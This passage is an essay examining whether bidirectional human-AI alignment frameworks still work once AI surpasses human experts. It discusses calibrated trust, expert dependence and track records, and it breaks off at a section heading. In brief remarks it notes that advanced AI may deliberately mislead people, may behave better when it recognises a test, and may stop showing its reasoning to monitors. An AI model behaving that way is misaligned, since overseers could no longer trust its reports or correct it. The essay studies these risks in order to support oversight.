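# Whether bidirectional alignment frameworks apply to superhuman AI systems

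## What do bidirectional alignment frameworks ask of people, and what is a superhuman AI system?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions and values. In most of this work, developers change the AI. They choose training data, write rules, collect people's judgments of a model's answers and adjust the model until it behaves as they want. People also change as they live and work with AI. Bidirectional alignment is the view that helping people understand, criticize, collaborate with and adapt to AI is also part of alignment, and that the two tasks are linked.

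The second task becomes harder once AI systems outperform experts. To understand and criticize a system, people seem to need to follow what it is doing, and it is not obvious that they can when the system is much better than they are. How much harder the task becomes depends on what the framework asks of people and on what "superhuman" means, since people use the word in several ways.

### The two directions

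Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) set out the framework in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* after reviewing 411 publications. They selected these from 34,213 publications in machine learning, natural language processing and human-computer interaction, dated between January 2019 and January 2024. They argued that alignment researchers mostly treated alignment as a static, one-way problem that is solved once the AI's objectives are made to match people's.

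Their definition combines two processes. "Aligning AI to humans", the AI-side direction, means training, steering and customizing AI according to what people specify. "Aligning humans to AI", the human-side direction, means studying how people's thinking and behavior adjust to AI, and helping them understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to it. "Humans" includes people who never use an AI system but are affected by it. A later version, *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), changed the wording to "aligning humans with AI", which sounds less like a demand that people conform, and described the human side as cognitive, behavioral and societal adaptation.

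Each direction has two research questions. On the AI side, the first is which human values researchers study for alignment and how people specify them. The second is how developers can build those values into AI. Shen and colleagues consider six possible alignment targets, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. They choose values, but note that different groups hold different values and that no single list suits everyone.

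Much of the standard vocabulary of alignment belongs to this side. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying the right goal, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the system to adopt it. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, happens when a system meets the stated goal in a way its designers did not want. In human feedback training, developers train a model on examples of good answers, have people rank its outputs, train a second model to predict those rankings, and adjust the first model to score well with the second. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI on tasks too hard or too numerous for them to judge unaided. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs.

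The third research question, the first on the human side, is how people might learn to perceive, explain and critique AI. Shen and colleagues include under it AI literacy, explanations designed for ordinary users, decisions about when to rely on a system, audits of deployed systems, and how people update their mental picture of what a system can do. The fourth question is how people and society change their behavior in response to AI, including delegating tasks, learning from AI tutors, and effects on creativity, jobs, social norms and regulation. *Human-AI Alignment*, a conference tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), divides the four questions into 11 sub-questions and 27 dimensions of research. It also lists people's roles in alignment as designers, overseers, collaborators, and subjects whom AI can persuade or manipulate.

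Shen and colleagues give two kinds of reason for counting this as alignment rather than just user training. First, some failures only appear in use. They cite an earlier study in which explanations that developers considered effective did not help people find a model's errors. Second, using AI changes the users. In another study they cite, writers who worked with AI assistance came to see writing differently and to write differently, which changed what they needed from the next assistant. A developer who fixed the target at the start would miss both these failures and these changes. The review also found that the human side had received little study in places. Most of the work on explanations tried to justify particular AI decisions, and much less of it taught people the general skills they need to use and question AI.

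### A doctor and a diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital gives a doctor a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays. The AI side of bidirectional alignment covers what the developers did beforehand, such as deciding how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm and training the model accordingly. The human side starts when the doctor first uses the model.

She needs to perceive the system roughly as it is. It reads an image, it has no access to the patient's cough or temperature, and its "80 percent" is an estimate based on past scans. She also needs an explanation of a particular result. If the software highlights the lower left lung, she can look there and compare. After some weeks she notices that it raises the alarm too often on scans from the portable machine, which the hospital uses for its sickest patients. Her critique is to report that the model may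 have picked up signs of the machine and not of the disease. She then recalibrates by relying on the model less for portable scans and about as much as before for the rest. This moves her toward calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable a system is on the task at hand. Finally, she changes how she works by reading each scan herself before she looks at the model's answer, and the department rewrites its rules about which scans need a second reader.

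These activities do not all require the same knowledge. To critique the model, she had to know what pneumonia looks like on film and what else might produce the same output. She could in principle have recalibrated with less knowledge, because lab tests and the course of the illness eventually show whether the model was right. She could have learned where to trust it by counting its correct and incorrect results for each machine type.

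If the model improves until it finds pneumonia on scans where no radiologist sees anything, the software will highlight a patch of lung that looks normal to her. She can no longer explain why the result is right or object to it based on what she sees, but the tally still works. In this example, the report's question becomes whether the human side has broken down or has only lost one of its parts.

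### Four senses of "superhuman"

The improved X-ray model is superhuman in a narrow sense because it outperforms the best human experts in one domain. A system that outperformed the best experts in nearly every domain would be superhuman in a general sense, which is roughly what people mean by superintelligence.

"Superhuman" can also refer to speed and volume. If a model reads scans no better than a doctor does but reads ten thousand of them overnight, she can't review all its work, even though she could follow any single reading.

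In the most demanding sense, a superhuman system's outputs are beyond comprehension, meaning people could not follow why they are right even with plenty of time and help. If help includes other AI systems that are good at explaining, fewer outputs will count as beyond comprehension than if it includes only textbooks and colleagues, and what counts will change as the explaining systems improve.

These senses are easy to confuse, and inferring one from another is usually a mistake. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but is easy to understand. A mediocre image classifier can be very hard to understand, because its behavior comes from millions of numerical weights that no person wrote. Being good at something and being hard to understand are separate properties, so a claim that greater ability makes a system harder to understand needs an argument.

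### Where AI stands in December 2026

In the narrow sense, AI is already superhuman or close to it in some kinds of expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research calculations with unpublished, checkable answers from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighboring specialty considerably longer. The paper tested AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search and run code. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the problems without human hints, at an average cost of under $3 each. The paper concludes that such agents now match world experts at calculation even in the experts' own specialties, and that they have greater breadth than any individual. However, each agent attempted the set only once, and the problems require extending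 known techniques rather than developing a new theory.

Superhuman AI in the general sense has not arrived, although AI is getting closer to it. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. It was about an hour in March 2025. By May 2026, METR warned on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. That November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty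 and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evidence on public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

METR explains that its time-horizon tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria of success, and that the human times are those of skilled people new to the project. An 8-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do whatever a professional does in an 8-hour day. Results are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests from the November update. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, though newer models have gone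 from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Work inside companies also looks harder than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80 percent reliability. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. In physics, Chandra and colleagues still see people choosing the problems. In their experience, agents lack a physicist's taste for what is interesting and are poor at switching from a question that proves too hard to a related one that is easier and just as good. They did not measure this.

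AI surpassed human reviewers in speed and volume some time ago in many settings. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The fifty physics calculations would each take an expert up to a day, or as much as ten working weeks in total, while Astra's whole run cost $116. Checking the answers by redoing them would take just as long, and one physicist couldn't do it alone, because nobody is an expert in holography, fluid flow and electronic structure at once.

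It is harder to say whether any current system produces work that people cannot understand, because benchmarks record whether an answer is right, not whether anyone could follow it. In the physics study, Chandra and colleagues at first marked wrong several of Astra's answers that turned out to be right. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. The experts could see their mistakes once they had a reason to look, but they were rechecking their own calculations with methods they knew. The episode is much weaker evidence about whether people could follow work in which the AI also supplies the method.

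### The objection

The case against applying the framework to superhuman systems fits in four steps.

1. The human-side direction works through understanding, critique and calibrated trust.
2. Understanding, critique and calibrated trust require people who can follow what the AI does.
3. People cannot follow what superhuman systems do.
4. So the human-side direction fails for superhuman systems.

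The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise can be challenged. First, the human side of alignment covers more than how well an individual understands a system. Shen and colleagues also include regulation, audits and the organization of work. A legislature can require hospitals to report a diagnostic model's misses even if no legislator can read an X-ray. A defender of the objection would reply that people still need to understand the risk to write sensible rules.

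Calibrated trust probably does not require people to understand the AI's reasoning either. The doctor who tallies the model's hits and misses adjusts her reliance on it without knowing why it is right. But her method is limited, because outcomes come in late and a task that nobody has done before has no track record.

The claim that people cannot follow superhuman systems depends on what "superhuman" means. If it means beyond comprehension, the claim is true by definition, and the open question is whether such systems exist or soon will. If it means better than the best experts in one domain, the physicists who found their own errors are evidence against the claim. If it means too fast or too voluminous to review, people can follow each output but lack the time to review them all, so they might sample the work or get help with it. An argument that uses evidence from physics benchmarks to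 draw conclusions about systems beyond comprehension switches between two meanings of "superhuman".

Someone could accept all three premises and still find "fails" too blunt, because a system can be far better than its users at one task and ordinary at another. For example, the doctor who cannot explain a reading can still decide when to order another test.

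## Do the frameworks assume AI that is no more capable than people?

The definition of bidirectional alignment sets no limit on how capable the AI may be. But most of the research behind it treats people as more capable than the AI, as Shen and colleagues noted in their 2024 review. They called for work on AI that outperforms its users but did not describe how people would understand and criticize such AI.

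Because the framework covers AI both weaker and stronger than people, its proponents need to explain how the human-side direction works with superhuman systems. If it covered only weaker AI, the objection that this direction runs into trouble with superhuman systems would only show where the framework stops applying.

### Which studies the review covers

Shen and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords such as "human", "alignment" and "trust", which left 2,136 papers. They kept the 411 that could help answer at least one of six questions. These covered which human values researchers had built into AI, how they had measured and integrated those values, how people interact with and come to understand AI, and how AI can serve groups with different values. None of the questions was about how capable the AI was compared with its users. Two people coded each paper, and their codes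 agreed 78 percent of the time, a figure that includes agreement by chance.

The review covers domain-specific systems and general-purpose models that aim to do any task "with performance comparable to a human's". That phrase probably describes what developers of general-purpose AI were trying to build, though it could be read as an upper limit. Shen and colleagues set no performance level for domain-specific systems, so a diagnostic model that outperformed every radiologist would fit their definition.

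Shen and colleagues would not have included it in their collection, though, because they focused on language models and text and excluded work on pure computer vision, audio, physical robots and games. Leaving out games matters most here, because people have had experience with superhuman AI in games for longer than in any other area. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Since then, players have studied with programs that they cannot beat. Shen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on how superhuman AI can improve human decisions, but they did not review the area systematically.

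Shen and colleagues also analyzed models' outputs but not their internal representations, which leaves out one possible way of understanding a system whose answers are hard to follow. Their collection ends in January 2024, before OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering. Their finding that most studies assume AI is less capable than people therefore partly reflects which studies they collected and when.

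### Assistants, partners and tutors

The review comes closest to a theory of capability when it discusses collaboration. Shen and colleagues ask how people can work with AI of "differing levels of capabilities" and sort the research by the role the AI plays. An assistant, such as a chatbot or a decision aid, supports a person who directs the work. A partner contributes its own strengths, and people may delegate tasks to it or design something with it. A tutor teaches people and can outperform them at some tasks.

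They found that in most of the collaboration studies, the AI was an assistant and "less capable than humans". They added that this might change over time and listed collaboration with AI of similar or superior ability among the topics needing more research.

Most studies cast AI as an assistant, but we can't tell from this how many of them depend on the AI being weaker than people. "Assistant" describes who gives the instructions, and an assistant can be better at the task than the person in charge. When GPT-6 Astra solved calculations that physicists had chosen for it, it was an assistant in this sense, and it was also as good as the world's experts. Some research on assistants should therefore carry over to much stronger AI. A study of how people phrase requests may hold up well, because people still have to say what they want, but a study in which people catch the assistant's mistakes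 may not hold up at all.

The tutor category also allows for an AI system that is more capable than a particular user, but this does not show that the framework covers a system more capable than everyone. The review's examples are programming, public speaking and communication between people. Many human teachers have these skills, so even when an AI tutor is far ahead of its student, an experienced teacher can still judge whether the lesson is sound. Nobody could do that if the tutor taught something that no person knew.

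The review's plans for future research have the same ambiguity. Shen and colleagues begin with the AI of the time, which they say lagged behind people in many tasks. For this AI they propose interfaces that let people request step-by-step justifications, tools that check whether an output is true, and ways for groups to validate outputs together. They then turn to AI with capabilities "surpassing" those of its users. They call for research into how individuals can interpret and validate outputs for tasks beyond their abilities, and how people can gain knowledge and skills from advanced AI. They also want people to be able to use such systems without losing their jobs or their sense of purpose.

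The review acknowledges the problem, but "beyond their abilities" covers two very different cases. A shopkeeper who asks a model to draft a lease may be unable to judge the result, but a lawyer can, so the shopkeeper's difficulty is finding and paying for one. A research group whose model produces an argument that no specialist can follow has no expert to consult. Justifications, checking tools and group review could all help the shopkeeper, because people can test these methods against expert opinion and improve them. It is unclear whether they would help the research group, and the review does not offer separate methods for that case.

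Shen and colleagues treated AI that surpasses its users as something to prepare for, but for many users in 2026 it is already normal.

### Assumptions that are harder to see

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they reviewed assume AI that is no more capable than people. Some of their own descriptions of the human side also seem to rely on this assumption, but they do not point this out.

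One is their account of critical thinking. They write that people need to compare their mental model of an AI system with their own mental model to judge whether the system is behaving rationally and ethically. This makes a person's own reasoning the standard, which is reasonable when she is good at the task. When the AI is better at it, a mismatch shows that one of them is wrong but not which one, and her confidence in herself may be misplaced. The physicists who initially marked Astra's correct answers as wrong were in this position.

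The comparison may work better for ethics than for rationality. A patient does not need to know more medicine than a diagnostic system to object that it shared her records with an employer. But she needs to find out that it did, and some ethical failures result from technical choices that only an expert would notice. The review also describes how people can adjust their confidence in a system based on its capability and track record, without relying on their own reasoning. The doctor does this when she keeps a tally of the X-ray model's results.

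The list of values that Shen and colleagues compiled is another hint that they assume AI no more capable than people. They started from an established psychological theory of human values and added a category, "Desired Values for AI Tools", with two parts, usability and human-likeness. They define human-likeness as resemblance to human intelligence and behavior, and they place transparency, explainability and comprehension under it. That grouping makes sense if AI becomes understandable by working the way people do. But a system that is useful because it finds solutions people would not think of could be hard to understand for the same reason, and usability would then conflict with human-likeness.

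In the introduction to their review, Shen and colleagues say that long-term alignment research tends to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with human or superhuman intelligence, and to imagine it "uninhibited by human interference". They present this as an example of one-way thinking. They say the two-way view would instead give people the agency to identify an AI system's risky intentions and block the resulting behavior while the system is in use.

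This criticism is partly right about research on superhuman AI. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that AI models should do most of the work of aligning superhuman models, by interacting with each other. People would play "a minimal role" and supervise only a small proportion of cases. But other proposals keep people involved. In AI debate, which researchers proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which made the better case. Shen and colleagues themselves include scalable oversight among the main challenges of alignment, which they describe as partly a matter of assisting human supervisors.

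The positive half of the claim has a larger problem. Blocking a system's behavior may take only an off switch and the authority to use it, but identifying risky intentions requires some way to find out what the system is trying to do. At the end of the same review, Shen and colleagues write that more complex systems are harder to interpret and control, that advanced AI may deliberately mislead people, and that researchers still need to develop reliable ways to detect this. They are listing as future work something they presented in the introduction as an advantage of the two-way view. The two passages are consistent if "empowering" people is an aim, but they conflict if it describes what the framework already provides, as a reader who stopped at the introduction could easily conclude.

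So the assumption is explicit in the review's discussion of collaboration but much less explicit in its discussion of critique, which is the part of the human side that the objection is directed at.

### The program since 2024

The abstract of the 2025 position paper does not settle this question. In it, Shen and colleagues describe the human side as adaptation to "rapidly advancing AI technologies", which suggests that they expect AI to keep improving. They name mutual understanding, long-term interaction design and the modeling of human values as significant gaps in the literature, but they do not specify a level of AI capability or discuss whether mutual understanding becomes harder to achieve as the difference between human and AI capability grows.

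Shen and colleagues went further in their tutorial at the NeurIPS machine learning conference on December 2, 2025, giving nearly half of the two hours of talks to speakers whose subjects included AI more capable than today's. Adam Kalai of OpenAI had 35 minutes and spoke on evaluation and oversight. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had 20 minutes and argued for building a trustworthy AI that predicts harm and has no goals of its own.

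Most of Kalai's examples concerned current systems. In one, a chatbot that was told to repeat the word "poem" forever eventually printed a real person's contact details from its training data. In another, a chatbot asked to suggest projects for "ece" offered early childhood education to a user called Ashley and electrical and computer engineering to a user called Anthony. These problems are obvious once somebody points them out, but they are hard to find among an enormous number of conversations. For the gender comparison, the researchers used a language model to search and checked its judgments of bias against people's. This is oversight of AI that is superhuman in volume, and people seem to manage it fairly well with help.

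For future AI, Kalai suggested similar techniques, including monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He noted the objection that future models may not write out their reasoning, and called the subject a wide-open area for research. He also gave the example of a program that looks safe but contains a hidden security flaw, and cited earlier work claiming that even a superintelligent overseer could not detect some harms of this kind. If that is right, teaching people to understand AI better would not enable them to detect every harm. Kalai still wanted people in the loop, though he did not specify in his slides what they would do.

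Shen's part of the tutorial dealt mainly with human values and how to measure whether models are aligned with them. She restated the framework and the research challenges from the 2024 review. The tutorial therefore covered both two-way alignment and the oversight of very capable AI, but did not combine them into one account.

The next event returned to more familiar ground. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, proposed a workshop for CHI 2026, the main conference on human-computer interaction, held in Barcelona in April. It had four goals:

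- turning values such as fairness and responsibility into design requirements
- finding ways for people to shape, critique and recalibrate generative AI as they use it
- evaluating alignment over time for individuals, communities and societies
- building a research community across disciplines

The goal on evaluation comes closest to addressing capability, since it covers how to sustain alignment as people change and as models acquire "more advanced reasoning and adaptive capabilities". The workshop's four themes include the long-term co-evolution of people and AI, but none covers what happens when AI becomes more capable than people.

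The choice of venue partly explains this. Researchers in human-computer interaction study people using systems that exist, and the organizers wanted to bring that community into alignment research. A 2025 workshop at the ICLR machine learning conference drew more than 100 submissions, and a session at CHI the same year filled its room with more than 100 people. Because this community studies how people steer and critique AI, it is also well placed to test when people can no longer do so, but such tests are not part of the proposal.

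### Other two-way frameworks

Other researchers have applied the two-way idea to quite different kinds of AI. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* (2025) applies it to schools, and calls for teachers and students to have the literacy to guide, challenge and improve AI systems. It predicts that AI will grow more powerful and expresses the hope that education will become fairer as it does. It does not explain how a student could improve a system that knows the subject much better than her teacher. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because a teacher can tell that a brilliant explanation is wrong for a particular class even if she couldn't have written it.

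*Co-Alignment* (2025) comes closer to the problem of comprehension. It argues that people and AI should adapt to each other's ways of thinking, and that this matters most where AI uses "non-human solution strategies". In its experiments, mutual adaptation raised a measure of how well the two sides worked together by 46 percent and made performance in unfamiliar conditions 23 percent more robust. However, computer programs stood in for the people, and the tasks took place in simple grid worlds with a limited set of signals. Because these programs adapt in the way their designers built them to, the results show that mutual adaptation can help two programs coordinate, but not whether a person could learn to follow a strategy that no person would have devised.

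A few works explicitly address AI much more capable than people. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) describes a future in which people and a superintelligence shape shared values together. By contrast, Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that mutual need will not keep the relationship good for people as AI grows more capable.

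The most concrete proposal came from within the bidirectional alignment community. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, presented at the 2025 ICLR workshop, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues asked how people could stay involved in training an AI whose solutions are too complex for them to judge. They adopted Shen and colleagues' point that human values change, so aligning a system once is not enough. They objected to methods in which people align a first AI, that AI helps align a stronger one, and so on, because people are no longer involved after the first step.

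Their method uses a superhuman "planner" and a second AI of roughly human ability. Developers regularly retrain the human-level AI on people's current values, using tasks that people can judge. The planner splits a hard problem into parts, and the human-level AI solves each part and rates the solution. The planner then combines the solutions, and an automatic checker tests whether the whole is correct. The planner's reward is the correctness score plus the sum of the ratings.

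That reward doesn't measure whether the assembled solution respects people's wishes. Mai and colleagues illustrate the risk with an AI agent booking a restaurant for a group. Asking each person which restaurants they like, finding one that suits everyone and booking a table are all harmless steps. If the agent combines them badly, it books a table at every restaurant anyone mentioned and only then looks for one that suits everyone. The method depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalization, the hypothesis that a planner rewarded for acceptable parts will learn to combine them acceptably.

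Mai and colleagues suggest three ways to make this more likely. Developers could restrict how the planner may combine parts, which would have ruled out the mass booking. They could keep the parts close to the limit of human-level difficulty, because simpler parts leave more of the important logic to the assembly. Or they could have the human-level AI judge a summary of the whole. The paper proposes a plan and reports no experiments. It leaves open whether the planner's internal goals would match the behavior it was rewarded for. The plan also needs a correctness checker, which exists for many problems in mathematics and programming but not for most questions of policy or medical judgment.

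This two-way framework allows for AI that is more capable than people, but it assumes that superhuman work can be divided into human-sized pieces. To make that work, it keeps people's role small. They supply and update their values, while an AI stands in for them in day-to-day judging. They do not have to understand the planner, criticize it or learn from it, so the framework leaves out most of what Shen and colleagues meant by the human side.

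## How much must a person understand about an AI system to trust it the right amount?

A person can trust an AI system the right amount without following its reasoning, as long as she has good evidence of how often it is right on tasks like hers. So the objection's second premise, that the human side of alignment needs people who can follow what the AI does, is not true of calibrated trust. But evidence of accuracy is harder to get for a superhuman system than for a human expert, and it leaves out part of what people need to know.

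### What calibrated trust is

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on autopilots, factory controls and other automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Calibration is how well that attitude matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Both can do harm. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

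Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so a person can have one without the other. A doctor may trust an X-ray model but read a scan without it because she has no time to start the software. She may also distrust the model but follow it because the hospital's rules require her to. Counting how often people accept an AI system's advice therefore does not measure how much they trust it.

A person's trust can also match a system's average accuracy but be wrong for every type of case. Suppose the X-ray model is right on 95 percent of scans from the hospital's fixed machine but only 50 percent of scans from the portable one, and two-thirds of the scans come from the fixed machine. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent. A doctor who expects that accuracy on every scan is right about the average, but she trusts the model too little on scans from the fixed machine and far too much on scans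 from the portable one. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far that trust attaches to particular functions and moments, and not just to the system as a whole.

Separate tallies for each machine would fix this, but she would only think to keep them if she suspected that the type of machine matters, and that takes some understanding of X-rays. If a system works in ways unfamiliar to everyone, people may sort its results into the wrong categories and never notice where it fails.

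### Four things to understand about a system

Lee and See found that people base their trust on three sorts of information: how well the automation performs, how it works, and what its designers built it for. For AI systems that learn from data, it helps to separate four things a person might understand:

- **Its aims:** what the system's behavior tends to bring about, including when nobody is checking.
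- **Its competence by domain:** how often it is right on each kind of task.
- **Its reasons for one output:** why it flagged this scan and not the one before.
- **Its inner workings:** how its internal calculations produce outputs in general.

"Aims" replaces "designers' purpose" because the two can differ. A trained model may learn a goal that its developers did not intend, whereas an autopilot has only the goals its engineers built in.

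People can understand any one of these without the others. The doctor with her tallies knows how competent the model is but not why it gives the answers it does. An engineer could have all of the model's numerical weights and still be unable to explain why it flagged a particular scan. Most patients know roughly what their doctor is trying to do for them but very little about how she decides.

According to Lee and See, trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, and trust based on an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its reliability. The finding about motives comes from research on close relationships between people, so it may not apply to machines. But the likely reason for it is that knowing an agent's aims gives some grounds for predicting what it will do in situations its record doesn't cover, and that seems true of machines too.

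### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

A spectator who barely knows the rules of chess can predict that the world champion will beat a club player, even though she can't predict any of the moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An editor once rejected Vinge's story about an intelligence greater than ours, saying nobody could write it.

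The article's main example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict its moves when they made it a better player than themselves. They still knew that it would play to win, and they could predict the result of its moves better than the moves. (In a game simple enough that people already know the best play, nobody can be unpredictably good, and the effect disappears.)

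Arbital contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, a spectator estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but her forecast of the result is very different. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that it has probably found something better than she saw, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, she concludes that it has randomly picked a bad one.

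When people criticize a system that is better than they are, a strange-looking answer is weak evidence of a mistake. Physicists who marked GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong found out that the answers were correct. However, a spectator has reason to trust Deep Blue's strange moves only if Deep Blue is good at chess and is trying to win.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, stresses the importance of understanding aims in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He can predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov will win because he knows and understands Kasparov's goals. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the turns. If the friend secretly meant to go somewhere else, her driving skill would take him there just as reliably.

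The rules of chess define winning, and Deep Blue's programmers wrote that aim into the program. Developers of today's language models don't write in an aim this way, so they have to infer it from the model's behavior. Competence is often easier to recognize than purpose. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine whose pipes and cables show that its builders were extremely capable, even if nobody can tell what it is for. Being well made is not enough reason to trust such a machine.

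### Trusting experts

People already depend on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gave the example of a patient who has good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis. She may not know the doctor's reasons, and might not understand them if she heard them. Hardwig argued that her belief is still rational, because otherwise most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational. He also argued that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a person who did so about everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

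Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. He noted that many coauthors on such a paper do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. The group understood the experiment collectively, though probably no single member understood it alone.

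Hardwig thought that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence that the expert's claim is true. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but rejects Hardwig's view of those reasons. The dispute matters more for the theory of knowledge than for calibrated trust, because both allow laypeople to defer to experts.

Two other parts of Hardwig's account matter more for AI. The chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and an expert's bias or lies are discovered mainly by other experts, who can test the arguments when laypeople generally can't. When a superhuman system produces a result that no person can follow, the chain ends with the system, and it has no human peers who could test its arguments. People could still be rational to believe the result, but they would lack the checking by other experts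 that makes deferring to a doctor fairly safe.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objected that Hardwig made laypeople's trust sound blind. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Arguments may help even when the novice can't judge them directly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned against judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they answer, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can do that too. This warning applies even more to language models, which are usually fluent whether or not they are right.

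Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of the five, and explained how a novice can judge them. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. A person who knows no astronomy can establish that astronomers know their subject by checking enough predictions like this. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a correct answer when a question has thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks a drug that works from all existing drugs.

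This argument doesn't require the expert to be human or to be only slightly better than the novice. If track records are available, people can trust a superhuman system the right amount without understanding any of its reasons.

### What a track record needs

An AI system's track record helps people trust it the right amount only if they learn the outcomes, conditions stay similar, someone independent checks the results, and the results are reported honestly.

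People learn the outcomes quickly when a system forecasts tomorrow's weather or designs a molecule that a laboratory can test, but slowly or never when it advises on how to run a school system for thirty years. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) adds that outcomes become harder to judge as systems grow more capable, because a very capable system that acts on its own advice may change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened without it.

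Even when every outcome is known, it takes a very long record to show that disasters are rare. If a system handles 300 similar cases without a failure, that shows with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1 percent, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing this way that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 cases without a failure, and nobody can collect that many for a decision that comes up only once.

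Similar conditions are hard to maintain because developers keep changing AI systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which RobotCorp, a fictional robot manufacturer, wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The paper ties the claim that the agent is safe to a particular model version, set of supporting software and set of permissions. If any of these changed, the agent could not add code to the products until it had passed its tests again. The paper still raises the concern that the agent could become more capable without any such change, by accumulating knowledge of the code and of the people reviewing it. People will also want to use a superhuman system on unsolved problems, where its record on solved ones may be a poor guide.

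Independence matters because agreement between checkers can be worth a lot or nothing. Goldman showed this with a calculation. Suppose one AI model endorses 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. Its endorsement is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so someone who began at even odds should now be 90 percent confident. If a second model is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1, or almost 99 percent. In general, the second endorsement multiplies the odds by

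P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) ÷ P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false).

If a second model is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right, its agreement adds no evidence, and neither would the agreement of a thousand such models. Models from different companies often learn from overlapping data with similar methods, so their agreement is probably worth something, but less than it appears. Human experts also share teachers and textbooks, but when a system is superhuman, people are less able to tell whether the models checking it share its errors.

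Conflicts of interest can distort reported results. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors. AI companies have a similar interest in the results of tests on their own models. Tests of advanced AI may also mislead because a model that can recognize a test may behave better during it than in use.

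Chess programs meet all four conditions, so hardly anyone doubts that they play better than people. Other narrow superhuman systems can come close if their results are quick and visible. Advice on large, unrepeated decisions with delayed effects is furthest from meeting the conditions, and these are among the decisions people would most want a superintelligence to help with.

### Would better tools make the reasons clear?

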